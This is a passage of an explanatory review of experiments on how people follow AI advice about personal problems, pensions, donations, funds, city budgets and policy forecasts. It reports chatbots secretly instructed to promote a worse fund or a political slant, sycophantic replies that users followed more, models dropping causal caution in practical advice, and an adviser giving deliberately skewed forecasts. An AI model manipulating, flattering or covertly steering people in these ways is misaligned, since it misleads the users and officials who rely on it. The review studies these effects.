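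The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. In eight of them, people discussed a problem from their chosen subject with the model, and the researchers tested every combination of three instructions to the model, each with two settings. The first instruction either stressed safety or kept it to a minimum. The second asked for either specific, practical steps or general advice. The third either included the person's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem, or left them out. In the ninth condition, the control, people talked with the same model about a hobby or interest.

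Among people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group. The figure was 77.7 per cent when the model had the person's data and 73.6 per cent when it did not. The true effect of the data could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to 8 percentage points, though it may be larger for commercial chatbots that remember months of conversation. Neither of the other two instructions reliably changed how often people followed the advice, though the safety instruction led the model to give slightly less of it.

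People followed advice most often on moderately severe problems, but even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62 per cent said they had followed it. The researchers used a language model to grade the main suggestion in each conversation by how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. On this measure, people followed high-stakes advice more than 60 per cent of the time, and the stakes were not reliably related to whether they followed it.

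Luettgau and colleagues infer that users do not adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. That goes a little beyond the data, because nobody assigned problems or stakes at random. Someone with a serious problem has stronger reasons to act, and the sensible step, such as seeing a doctor, may be obvious. They could be more careful about advice than someone with a trivial problem and still follow it as often.

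All these figures rely on participants' own reports, which nobody checked. A "yes" might mean resigning from a job or going to bed early once, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. A more basic problem is that nobody recorded what participants intended to do before the conversation. If the woman with the job offer already meant to ring her father's doctor and the chatbot suggested it, she could truthfully report that she had followed the advice, although it had not changed her decision. The 75.6 per cent will include some people like her.

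People who found the advice surprising were more likely to follow it, which suggests real influence, because surprising advice is less likely to be something they had already planned. Younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users also followed the advice more often. In an exploratory analysis, people whom the model had flattered more were also more likely to follow it, although the model's overall level of sycophancy made no reliable difference. These are correlations, and the kind of person who attracts a certain style of advice may also be inclined to act on it.

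The control group talked only about hobbies, but GPT-4o gave them advice too, at a rate of about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and 59.5 per cent later said they had acted on it. The difference between this figure and the 75.6 per cent for personal conversations therefore does not show that AI advice changed the behaviour of 16 people in every 100. The personal conversations contained more suggestions, which gave people more chances to follow at least one, and people may be more willing to act on a problem than on a hobby.

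The researchers told all nine groups that the advice came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution. Three people in four still reported following it. Since every group received the warning, the trial cannot show whether the figure would have been higher without it.

### Whether the advice did any good

Little of the advice was plainly bad. Clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors rated thousands of sample replies, and the researchers used these ratings to train a second model that screened GPT-4o's messages during the conversations. The system replaced any message that this model flagged as harmful with a newly generated one. A later manual review found that 0.09 per cent of all messages were potentially harmful, and that 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one without the filter. However, the experts agreed only weakly about what counted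 as harmful, so the standard is uncertain. The low rate also applies to a general population discussing ordinary problems, with few technical questions that a doctor or lawyer could mark right or wrong.

Even if following the advice was rarely a mistake, discussing a personal problem did not improve well-being more than discussing a hobby did. Well-being was a single score combining questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby, by 0.09, as might be expected after 20 minutes on their troubles. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. People whose data the model had were slightly better off than those whose data it lacked, but no better off than the hobby group. In each condition, between 6 and 8 per cent of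 people moved into the range that indicates possible depression or anxiety, or got noticeably worse.

People who said they had followed the advice did improve more than those who said they had not. The same was true in the hobby group, where the advice had nothing to do with their problems. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives both act on suggestions and feel better, or perhaps following almost any suggestion improves mood a little.

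The trial shows that many people report acting on AI advice and that this did not visibly improve their lives within a month, but not that they should have ignored the advice. Somebody who applies for a better job on a chatbot's advice may not have had an interview three weeks later. The trial also compared only two uses of a chatbot, with no group that talked to a friend, a counsellor or nobody.

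### A pension experiment with two recommendations

A pension experiment in South Korea avoided the problem of unrecorded intentions by randomly assigning people different advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited 400 employees aged 35 to 55 with workplace pensions in which the employee chooses the investments and bears the risk. Each participant divided an imaginary balance among eleven products, using a table of past returns and risks. They then saw a portfolio from an AI system and could revise their own. Participants received a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won (very roughly 40 cents to 20 dollars), based on a computer simulation of what their final portfolio would be worth when they turned 60.

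Half of the participants saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, with 60 per cent in high-risk products, and half saw a conservative one from GPT-4o, with 20 per cent. Both OpenAI models worked from the same table. The researchers asked each model the same question 100 times and used its most common answer, which appeared 32 times from GPT-4 Turbo and only 16 times from GPT-4o, so the advice an ordinary saver gets by asking once depends partly on chance.

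To measure how far the advice carried over into people's choices, Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio on a line between the two recommendations. If A is the aggressive portfolio, C the conservative one and p the portfolio of a participant, each written as a list of eleven shares, then

position of p = (A − C) · (p − C) / |A − C|²

The dot means multiplying matching entries of two lists and adding the results. |A − C|² is the sum of the squared differences between A and C. The formula gives 0 for the conservative portfolio, 1 for the aggressive one and 0.5 for an even mixture of the two.

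Because assignment was random, the two groups started with about the same average. The gap between their final averages would have been about 0 if everybody had ignored the advice and exactly 1 if everybody had copied it. The actual gap was 0.368 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.303 to 0.433), so about 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations passed through to people's own portfolios.

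Unlike a simple comparison of portfolios before and after the advice, this design cancels out the changes some people make whenever they get a second chance, because those changes occur in both groups. The drawback is that it also cancels out the influence of anything the two recommendations share. Both spread the money over at least seven products, for example, so a person who diversified after seeing either one adds nothing to the 37 per cent.

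Choi and colleagues found that 81 per cent of participants revised their portfolios. Of those who did, 95 per cent moved toward the recommendation, covering about half the distance on average. The average was 0.41 of the distance when people who changed nothing were included. This figure is equivalent to the weight of advice for a choice among many products, and is close to the 0.45 that Logg and colleagues found when people guessed a stranger's weight. Adding a short explanation of the recommendation made no reliable difference.

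### More risk, but no better bargain

The advice changed how much risk people took:

| | Difference between the two AI portfolios | Resulting difference between people's final portfolios | Share passed through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly return | 3.1 points | 1.2 points | 39% |
| Volatility | 6.3 points | 2.1 points | 34% |
| Share in high-risk products | 40 points | 13.7 points | 34% |
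| Share in very-high-risk products | 20 points | 8.1 points | 40% |
| Sharpe ratio | −0.07 | 0.01 | none detectable |

The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's expected return above that of a safe product, divided by the portfolio's volatility. It measures extra return per unit of risk. In the product table, the aggressive portfolio had an expected return of about 6.0 per cent a year and a volatility of 9.6, compared with about 2.9 per cent and 3.3 for the conservative one. The safe product returned about 0.8 per cent. The ratios are (6.0 − 0.8) / 9.6, or about 0.54, for the aggressive portfolio and (2.9 − 0.8) / 3.3, or about 0.61 using unrounded figures, for the conservative one.

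The two portfolios thus offered roughly the same trade-off between risk and return, at very different levels of risk, so nobody stood to gain much by following the advice. Even the conservative portfolio's small advantage depends on assuming that the products' returns are independent. If the returns have a correlation of 0.2, the ranking reverses.

The influence could still be harmful. People exposed different shares of their savings to large losses depending on which of two models advised them, and neither model had any information about their debts, health or tolerance for risk. A cautious saver who moved halfway to the aggressive portfolio may now hold more risk than they want, while a timid saver with 20 years to go may have needed to take more risk. If reliance is judged by whether it serves a person's own aims, the same revision could be over-reliance for the first saver and sensible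 for the second, and an average over 400 people does not distinguish between them.

Some participants probably gave the AI's advice too little weight. When asked afterwards, 27 per cent said they believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3 per cent. Those who wrongly believed it moved about 14 per cent of the way to the AI's recommendation, compared with 26 per cent for everybody else. They may have discounted the advice because they overrated their original portfolio, or they may have come to overrate it afterwards to justify their decision.

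### When people trust one adviser more but act the same

In the pension experiment, every adviser was an AI and only the advice differed. The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues instead varied the adviser, and found similar donations after AI advice, human advice and no advice. Of its 572 participants, 423 decided how they would split £97 between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets, if they won the money in a lottery. The chatbot was OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5, and everyone knew which kind of adviser the researchers had promised them.

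On a seven-point scale, people rated the chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.64 on average and the human advisers' at 4.35. They also said the chatbot had changed their minds somewhat more. The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words, compared with the humans' 65. Yet people gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

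The paper's title states that neither kind of advice changes behaviour, which is too strong. The difference of £4.60 between the chatbot group and the group without advice has a margin of error of nearly £6. The experiment might still have produced these figures if AI advice had reduced donations by £10, about a third. The results do make it unlikely that the chatbot's large lead in trust produced an equally large change in giving.

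The transcripts suggest this was because the chatbot and the human advisers recommended almost the same donations, though their manner differed greatly. When they named a sum, the chatbot suggested £36.70 on average and the human advisers £35.90. When the researchers had the model make the decision on its own, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, its suggestions moved toward what people were already inclined to do. People could therefore find the chatbot far more convincing than a stranger without being persuaded to do anything different.

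Investment experiments at City, University of London, now City St George's, also compared what people think of an adviser with what they do with its advice. Musso's *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* describes two studies in which 716 people invested for real money with advice from an AI or a human. Musso and Kappes (2023) report that 138 people played 32 rounds in the first study and 578 played 26 rounds in the second. People preferred human advisers, but the two kinds of advice influenced their investments equally. In the donation experiment, people rated the machine more favourably, but their behaviour did not follow their ratings either.

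Other studies do find that the source of advice matters. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang and colleagues worked with a large European savings bank to send customers investment advice, either from an AI alone or from an AI with a human banker who had the final say. The bankers did not make the advice worse, and customers were more likely to follow it when a banker had been involved. In a study by Merkle, cited in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants instead followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's. These results do not fit a general rule that people trust machines too much or too little. People may be more willing to follow advice from a banker they know than from an anonymous professional in an experiment.

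### When following is a mistake

An outsider cannot judge most financial choices to be wrong, because people differ in how much risk they are willing to bear. Greubel and colleagues designed a choice that avoids this problem. Participants decided how much to invest in an index fund in each period, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One provider charged a lower commission on each purchase, and the other took a smaller share of the final value. For almost any amount invested, one provider is better whatever the market does.

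Suppose one provider charges £1 per purchase and 10 per cent of the final value, while the other charges £5 and 4 per cent. For somebody who invests £100 at a time, the first leaves (100 − 1) × 0.90 = £89.10 and the second leaves (100 − 5) × 0.96 = £91.20. Market returns multiply both amounts by the same factor, so the second provider leaves the investor with more whether the market rises or falls. For somebody who invests £50 at a time, the amounts are £44.10 and £43.20, so the first provider is always better. Few people work this out in their heads, so advice could be useful.

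Some participants chose a provider alone, and others first talked to a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which had hidden instructions to promote one provider chosen at random. Compared with people who got no advice, the share who chose correctly was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted the better provider and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. The drop is over-reliance on any definition, because those people would have done better without the chatbot and differences in values can't explain their choice.

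On these figures, the chatbot would have to promote the better provider more than about 55 per cent of the time to do more good than harm, assuming people responded to it in the same way however often it was right. The equivalent figure for Shaw and Nave's puzzles was about 36 per cent. An adviser that argues for its answer in conversation can do more damage when wrong than one that only supplies the answer, although the two tasks differ in too many other ways for a firm comparison.

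In another condition, the chatbot was presented as the service of a bank that would profit if the investor chose the provider it promoted. The investors knew this, and the chatbot influenced them just as much. Human advisers who earned a commission also steered people, but less effectively. The bank's chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 9.9 percentage points more than they did when promoting the better provider, and lowered it by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. Participants who worked as financial advisers narrowed the gap but did not close it.

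Most chatbots have no hidden instruction to sell the worse fund, so the harm from following them depends on the quality of their usual advice. Greubel and colleagues summarise several studies of that quality. Choukhmane and colleagues found that following language models' advice could move households closer to several textbook rules for lifetime saving and investing, but the outcome depended on both the advice and the questions people asked. Ross and Lo found that models may rely too heavily on a customer's stated tolerance for risk and respond too little to other relevant circumstances. The woman with the job offer might tell a chatbot that she is comfortable with risk and get a portfolio full of shares, even though she may soon need the money for her father's care.

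Cautious advice can also be costly. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the language models tested recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did, with little reduction in long-term volatility. It estimates that an investor could forgo up to £42,000 over 20 years for every £100,000 invested, although human advisers' fees cancelled much of their advantage. Even an overcautious portfolio may be much better than leaving the money in a current account, but somebody who gives up a good, cheap portfolio for it loses money. Whether following the advice is a mistake therefore depends partly on what the person would have done without it.

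### Why trust, reported following and paid choices disagree

The results differ partly because the studies compared different things. Maier and colleagues and the City experiments compared one adviser with another, and the advisers in the donation experiment suggested almost the same sum. The pension study and the main comparison by Greubel and colleagues kept the adviser the same and reversed the advice. People's choices then changed substantially, by more than a third of the difference between the recommendations in one case and by more than 20 percentage points in the other. Even a much more trusted adviser will not change people's behaviour much if it recommends what they were already inclined to do.

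Trust ratings also depend on qualities that need not affect a decision. Someone can give a high score to a chatbot that answers at length, explains its reasons and stays polite, then keep to their original plan. A reason for distrust may have just as little effect. In the fund experiment, an obvious financial motive to mislead did not weaken the chatbot's influence, so doubts about an adviser do not protect people who cannot judge the advice for themselves.

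Self-reports of following advice have a different weakness, because they include people who would have acted the same way without the advice and count someone who took one small step out of ten as a follower. The pension experiment recorded how many percentage points people moved, so it gives a more modest picture of partial movement toward the advice. If its participants had only answered yes or no to whether they had followed the AI, many of the 81 per cent who revised their portfolios might well have said yes, giving a figure much like the 75.6 per cent in the British trial.

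Experiments with paid choices also have limits. Nobody's retirement depended on the Korean portfolios, and the money in the donation experiment came from a lottery that most participants would lose. People may weigh advice differently when it concerns their own marriage, and only the British trial followed participants into their daily lives. A better test would combine the two approaches by asking people what they intend to do about a real problem, having the model recommend one of two reasonable courses at random, and checking a month later how far the two groups had diverged. Researchers could use records such as job applications or medical appointments where people agree to share them.

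## Experiments on public policy and official decisions

Over-reliance on AI advice in a personal decision, such as how to invest a pension, mostly harms the person who took the advice. An official who over-relies on it can harm people who never saw the advice, such as passengers who lose a bus route. Few experiments have examined official decisions, and none tested serving officials with a chatbot. The experiments with serving officials used mock prediction systems, the main chatbot experiment used members of the public, and the studies of more recent models had no human participants.

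### Prediction systems before chatbots

Governments were using algorithms to score people long before chatbots existed. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud after an algorithm helped select families for investigation. In a 2023 paper, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether such systems could lead officials into automation bias or selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype.

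In one experiment, 605 people in the Netherlands judged teachers with the help of a prediction that contradicted other evidence about the teachers' performance. Participants who believed the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who believed it came from a human expert. A second experiment with 904 people gave the same result. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and people were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

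The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the benefits scandal had become national news. They showed no automation bias either, and no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the scandal had made officials alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group of civil servants from before the scandal.

The researchers tested for automation bias by comparing how people responded to advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. People who followed bad advice equally from both would have shown no bias on this test, so these results don't show that people used the predictions well.

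*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which serving Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and adding explanations did not change their trust. Officers like these may well catch an AI's mistakes, but a fair recommendation would not correct their own biases. Advice that people follow only when they already agree with it hardly changes their decisions, though it may make them more certain.

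### Knowledge of AI in a military task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people who understand AI rely on it more wisely. They studied about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country or to an enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the recommendation to an AI or to a human analyst, and made it right or wrong at random.

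Horowitz and Kahn also gave each person a score for knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with middle scores and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

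The curve measures how much people followed the advice, not how much they over-relied on it, because the advice was right or wrong at random. The fall at the top of the scale is also based on few people. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they separated right advice from wrong, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Members of the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0 per cent of these rounds and cadets in 3.9 per cent.

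Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could be misled. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates of over-reliance were 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex and skill at the task.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 45.1 and 44.4 per cent of rounds. These figures probably exaggerate under-reliance. The AI gave advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, so five easier rounds for each of 702 people should produce about 1,560 rounds with AI advice. That is close to the 1,592 rounds in the published comparison, which suggests that the comparison includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the person. If so, somebody who identified an aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it was counted as rejecting correct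 advice.

The comparison doesn't establish that military training made the cadets more careful, because the two groups differed in other ways. The public answered in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known, and the cadets answered three years later. The cadets were all at an American academy, and 72 per cent of them were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public group. They were also much better at identifying aircraft in the practice rounds (77 per cent correct, compared with 52). The cadets did respond to information about reliability, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference.

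### City budgets and a politically biased chatbot

Dividing a budget has no correct answer, unlike identifying an aircraft as friendly or hostile. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, therefore varied the advice and measured whether people's budgets changed with it, as the Korean pension experiment did with portfolios. They asked each of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States to act as a mayor distributing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans.

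Participants first made their own allocation and submitted it to a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The chatbot commented on the allocation, and participants discussed it with the chatbot for at least three exchanges before making a final one. Hidden instructions gave the chatbot a liberal slant for some participants and a conservative slant for others, while a third group got a neutral version. None of the participants knew the chatbot might be biased.

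People moved money in the direction of the chatbot's slant even when it opposed their own party's views:

| Average change in share of the budget | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Welfare | −2.7 points | +3.4 points |
| Public safety | +3.0 points | −6.6 points |
| Veterans | +5.5 points | −1.8 points |

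With a $10 million budget, the average Democrat in this condition would have moved about $840,000 from education and welfare to safety and veterans, and the average Republican would have moved about as much the other way. The table compares budgets before and after the conversation. The difference from the changes made by people with the neutral chatbot was statistically significant in 12 of the 16 comparisons across both parties, both slants and all four services.

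People's party affected their initial views more than whether those views changed. In their discussion, Fisher and colleagues write that a chatbot that shared a person's politics moved that person even further, but the largest average changes they report came from chatbots with opposing politics. This may be because people who already agreed with the chatbot had less room to change their views.

The same participants also gave opinions on obscure political topics before and after asking the chatbot about them. One was the Lacey Act of 1900, an American wildlife law that liberals tend to support. After talking to the conservative chatbot, members of both parties became less favourable to the topics liberals support, and the odds of a more conservative shift were about four times as high as with the neutral chatbot. The liberal chatbot had no more effect on these topics than the neutral one,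 because the neutral one also moved both parties in a liberal direction, despite being instructed to be neutral.

About 54 per cent of participants who used a biased chatbot noticed the bias. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between their shifts and those of participants who did not notice. This does not establish that noticing makes no difference, because the groups were small and the researchers did not assign anyone to notice. But it agrees with the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, in which investors who knew that a bank's chatbot had a financial motive followed its advice just as much. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people shifted somewhat less on a few of the measures, which is only weak evidence of a protective effect.

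The bias may be hard to resist because a chatbot can slant an answer without saying anything false, so an official could check every fact and still miss it. An automated analysis of the conversations found that the biased and neutral chatbots used similar persuasive techniques but emphasised different things. The conservative chatbot talked more about security and the debt owed to veterans, while the liberal one talked more about fairness and investment.

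The experiment did not establish what participants wanted from their budgets, so it is unclear whether they over-relied on the chatbot. Some may have learned something useful about veterans' services. But participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, and people with similar politics ended up with different budgets as a result. The participants were not mayors, the model is now very old, and nobody checked whether the shifts lasted beyond the session.

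### Forecasts with more than one adviser

Officials usually have more than one source of advice. A town might buy its own forecasting system, and its staff might also ask a chatbot on their phones. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studied this arrangement with 69 participants in a university course. In its "City Manager Game", participants forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a municipal grant programme, received advice, and forecast again, over 32 rounds. The advice appeared to come from the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had written all the numbers beforehand. The game therefore tested how people respond to labels and figures, not to a conversation.

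When participants saw one adviser at a time, the best-fitting weights were 0.65 for the city's AI and 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human expert. Averaging the weight of advice person by person instead put the city's AI lowest, at 0.38, with the personal AI at 0.41 and the human expert at 0.44. The first method gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the person's own forecast. Because the uncertainty is wide and the tasks came in a fixed order, the game provides no good evidence that people prefer an AI to a human or the reverse.

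In the rounds with competing advice, both advisers were AIs, so people never had to weigh a human adviser against an AI. Their final forecasts put a weight of 0.37 on the city's AI, 0.28 on the personal AI and 0.35 on their own first forecast. Forecasts became more accurate after advice. In the first part of the game, for example, the average error fell from 69.4 to 45.6. Every group received advice, so some of that improvement may have come from having a second try.

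Liu and Sinchaisri also asked whether the city's system could correct for a mistaken chatbot by erring in the opposite direction. Their rule was

adjusted city advice = 2 × true value − personal AI's advice

Suppose 500 people will apply for the grant, an official first guesses 520, and the personal AI predicts 560. The city's system would then recommend 440. With the weights above, the official's final forecast is 0.35 × 520 + 0.37 × 440 + 0.28 × 560, or about 502. If the city's system had recommended 500, the final forecast would have been about 524. In the experiment, adjusted advice reduced the average error but didn't eliminate it.

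The same adjustment misleads an official who never opens the chatbot. If that official gave the city's AI a weight of 0.65, as people did when it appeared alone, the forecast would be 468, compared with 507 after honest advice. Liu and Sinchaisri prove for a simplified model that an adviser can fully offset a predictable chatbot only if people always consult it or never do. When people in the game had to type a code to get the personal AI's advice, they got it in 20 to 51 per cent of rounds, depending on the code's length and the time allowed. Twenty of the 69 never got it.

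Using the rule also requires knowing the true value, which the researchers knew but a real city would not. Even with an approximate version, a public body would be giving its staff figures it believed were wrong, which would make it hard to hold anyone responsible for a bad forecast.

### Missing caution about cause and effect

Policy advice usually depends on a claim that one thing causes another. Suppose bus routes with new shelters carry more passengers than routes without them. The shelters may have attracted the passengers, or the council may have built them on routes that were already busy. If the second explanation is right, building more shelters will cost money without attracting more passengers.

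Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether language models point out when a correlation does not justify a causal claim. He wrote six scenarios containing such correlations, all about organisations that had adopted generative AI. Some prompts asked for an academic assessment of the evidence and others for practical advice. He gave 60 prompts of each type to OpenAI's GPT 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which produced 480 answers in total. The elements of a cautious answer were an admission that the evidence was insufficient, a specific reason such as the lack of a control group, and a proposal for further checks.

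Depending on the model, 91.7 to 100 per cent of answers were cautious in the academic setting, compared with 6.7 to 18.3 per cent in the practical setting. Only one of the 200 practical prompts that asked for a concrete recommendation, or for reasons to support one, got a cautious answer. The models could evidently detect the problem, but their answers seldom mentioned it to someone who wanted to act.

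Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their practical advice "from the perspective of causal relationships", and their answers were cautious again in 71.4 to 100 per cent of cases. This would be an easy remedy if organisations built the question into their procedures. It would help less if officials had to think of the question themselves, because those who do have probably already spotted the problem. Okumura suggests having one AI system write the proposal and another audit its causal claims.

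The experiment does not show that the follow-up question improves the models' judgment, because caution was the right response in all six scenarios. A model that gave cautious answers whenever anyone mentioned causes would have got a perfect score. A fair test would include scenarios with strong evidence, such as a well-run randomised trial, and count how often the question led to needless caution, which could delay a good policy.

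This study shows a fault in the advice, but nobody acted on that advice, so the study does not show how often officials would notice the fault. The fault is harder to spot than the wrong instructions in Skitka's flight simulator, because a sound recommendation and an unsound one can cite the same correct figures. The study's scenarios also concerned organisations' use of AI, not transport or welfare.

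### Different models, different budgets

The choice of model can also change the advice. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a national social budget among twelve areas, from pensions to migration. Each model did this six times for Spain, with $390 billion to spend, and six times for Germany, with $1.2 trillion. The prompts for the two countries differed only in the budget and a short description of the country's problems, such as youth unemployment in Spain and the integration of refugees in Germany.

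For Spain, Claude allocated an average of 25.6 per cent of the budget to pensions and older people, DeepSeek 16.4 per cent and GPT-4o 7.9 per cent. The difference between Claude and GPT-4o is about $69 billion a year. For Germany, the figures were 19.7, 13.7 and 8.0 per cent. Claude's budgets were closer to those of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, than to those of the other American models, so the models did not divide along national lines. Only Claude changed its priorities substantially between the two countries.

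All four gave pensions far less than the 40 to 45 per cent of social spending that Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán take as typical of European governments, and gave housing about four times its usual share. A finance minister who adopted such a budget would have to cut the incomes of millions of pensioners.

The comparison with real budgets is weaker evidence against the models than it may seem. The prompt described each country's problems but apparently not what its government already spent or had promised, and actual pension spending reflects decades of legal commitments. The twelve areas also include education, which is not in the study's reference shares for European social spending, so any money for education had to come from other areas. An even split among twelve areas would give pensions 8.3 per cent, close to GPT-4o's figure, so that model may have spread the money roughly evenly.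 A real budget also isn't necessarily right. These objections don't explain why the models differed so much from one another, since all received the same categories and prompt.

The experiment by Fisher and colleagues suggests that such differences could affect people's decisions, since participants moved their budgets towards whichever slant they encountered. But those slants came from deliberate instructions, and no experiment has yet given officials budgets that different models produced without such instructions and compared the officials' decisions. If many public bodies consulted the same model, it might push them all in the same direction.

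### How public decisions differ from private ones

The woman with the job offer and the official with the bus route may get equally good or bad advice, but an error has different consequences:

| | Her job offer | His bus route |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Mostly she and her family | Passengers and taxpayers |
| Who must answer for it | Mainly she herself | The official and the council |
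| Who checks the decision | Anyone she chooses to ask | Managers, councillors and sometimes auditors |
| When an error shows | Often within months | Perhaps after years, mixed with other causes |

None of the experiments described so far gave the same person the same advice for a decision about themselves and for one about others, so it remains unknown whether people take more care when strangers bear the harm. Horowitz and Kahn proposed comparing military with civilian tasks, but the West Point study again used only a military one. Military history shows that accepting a computer's wrong identification and rejecting a correct one can both kill people who had no part in the decision. In 2003, automated identification errors contributed to two accidents in which Patriot missile systems killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner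 after rejecting a correct identification by the ship's computer, as Kahn and colleagues recount.

Accountability might make officials more careful, or it might encourage them to follow the AI so that they have something to blame. None of the policy experiments varied accountability, but Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). They found less automation bias among participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that accountability makes people more careful, although the participants answered to a researcher, and officials who answer to a council or to voters may respond differently.

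Governments usually rely on extra reviewers to catch errors, but some errors have still reached published government documents. Skitka tested a small version of this safeguard and found that adding a second crew member did not reduce errors. Two students at a screen are not very comparable to a council committee, whose members may have different interests and more time. But reviewers who read only the finished recommendation may never learn what the AI model left out, and those who use the same model to check it are not checking it independently.

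No experiment has isolated the effect of a delay before errors show, because Shaw and Nave always combined immediate feedback with payment. In most of the City Manager Game, participants learned the outcome after every round, which few real officials can do. Someone who recommends cutting a bus route may have changed jobs before anyone can tell whether the passengers found another way to travel.

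### Proposed principles for policymakers

Public bodies must make decisions before all these experiments are done, and several groups have already proposed rules. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias. The West Point results are consistent with that advice but don't show that it works.

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) proposes five principles for civilian policy: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Control means that officials decide what to use a model for and remain able to do the work without it. Rigour means treating all model output as unverified until someone has checked it against original sources and expert judgment. Accountability means that a named person answers for each decision, and fairness means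 that officials look for groups and views the model has left out.

Fourie and colleagues do not test whether these proposals lead to better decisions. Existing experiments suggest that some will be harder to carry out than to write down. Telling Skitka's students to verify every instruction had no effect, so a rule about rigour probably needs time and staff for checking. Checking against sources would catch an invented statistic, but it could miss an unsupported causal claim or a slant created only by emphasis. The requirement to consult experts and look for missing views seems more useful for those problems.

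Transparency means that officials state where and how they used a model, in more detail when it contributed to the substance than when it only corrected the grammar. Fourie and colleagues themselves disclose that a model drafted their summary table and helped with editing. Disclosure lets the public and reviewers scrutinise the decision, but it comes too late to protect the official who took the advice. Fisher's participants all knew they were talking to an AI, and their budgets still shifted in the direction of its bias.

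## Experiments on disclaimers, warnings and stated uncertainty

Researchers have tested whether disclaimers and stated uncertainty reduce over-reliance. Stated uncertainty is more promising because, unlike a disclaimer, it can show people which answers to check.

### Why a fixed warning differs from stated uncertainty

In the earlier example, an AI gets 80 of 100 questions right. If a banner above every answer warns that the AI may be wrong, 80 of the answers are still right. Newcomers may learn from the banner that chatbots make mistakes, but no one can use it to work out which 20 answers to doubt.

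Suppose instead that the model hedges, meaning that it adds words of doubt, on 60 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones. It then hedges on 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones:

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 8 | 12 | 20 | 40% |
| Unhedged answers | 72 | 8 | 80 | 90% |
| All answers | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |

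In probabilities, the calculation is

share of hedged answers that are right = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.40

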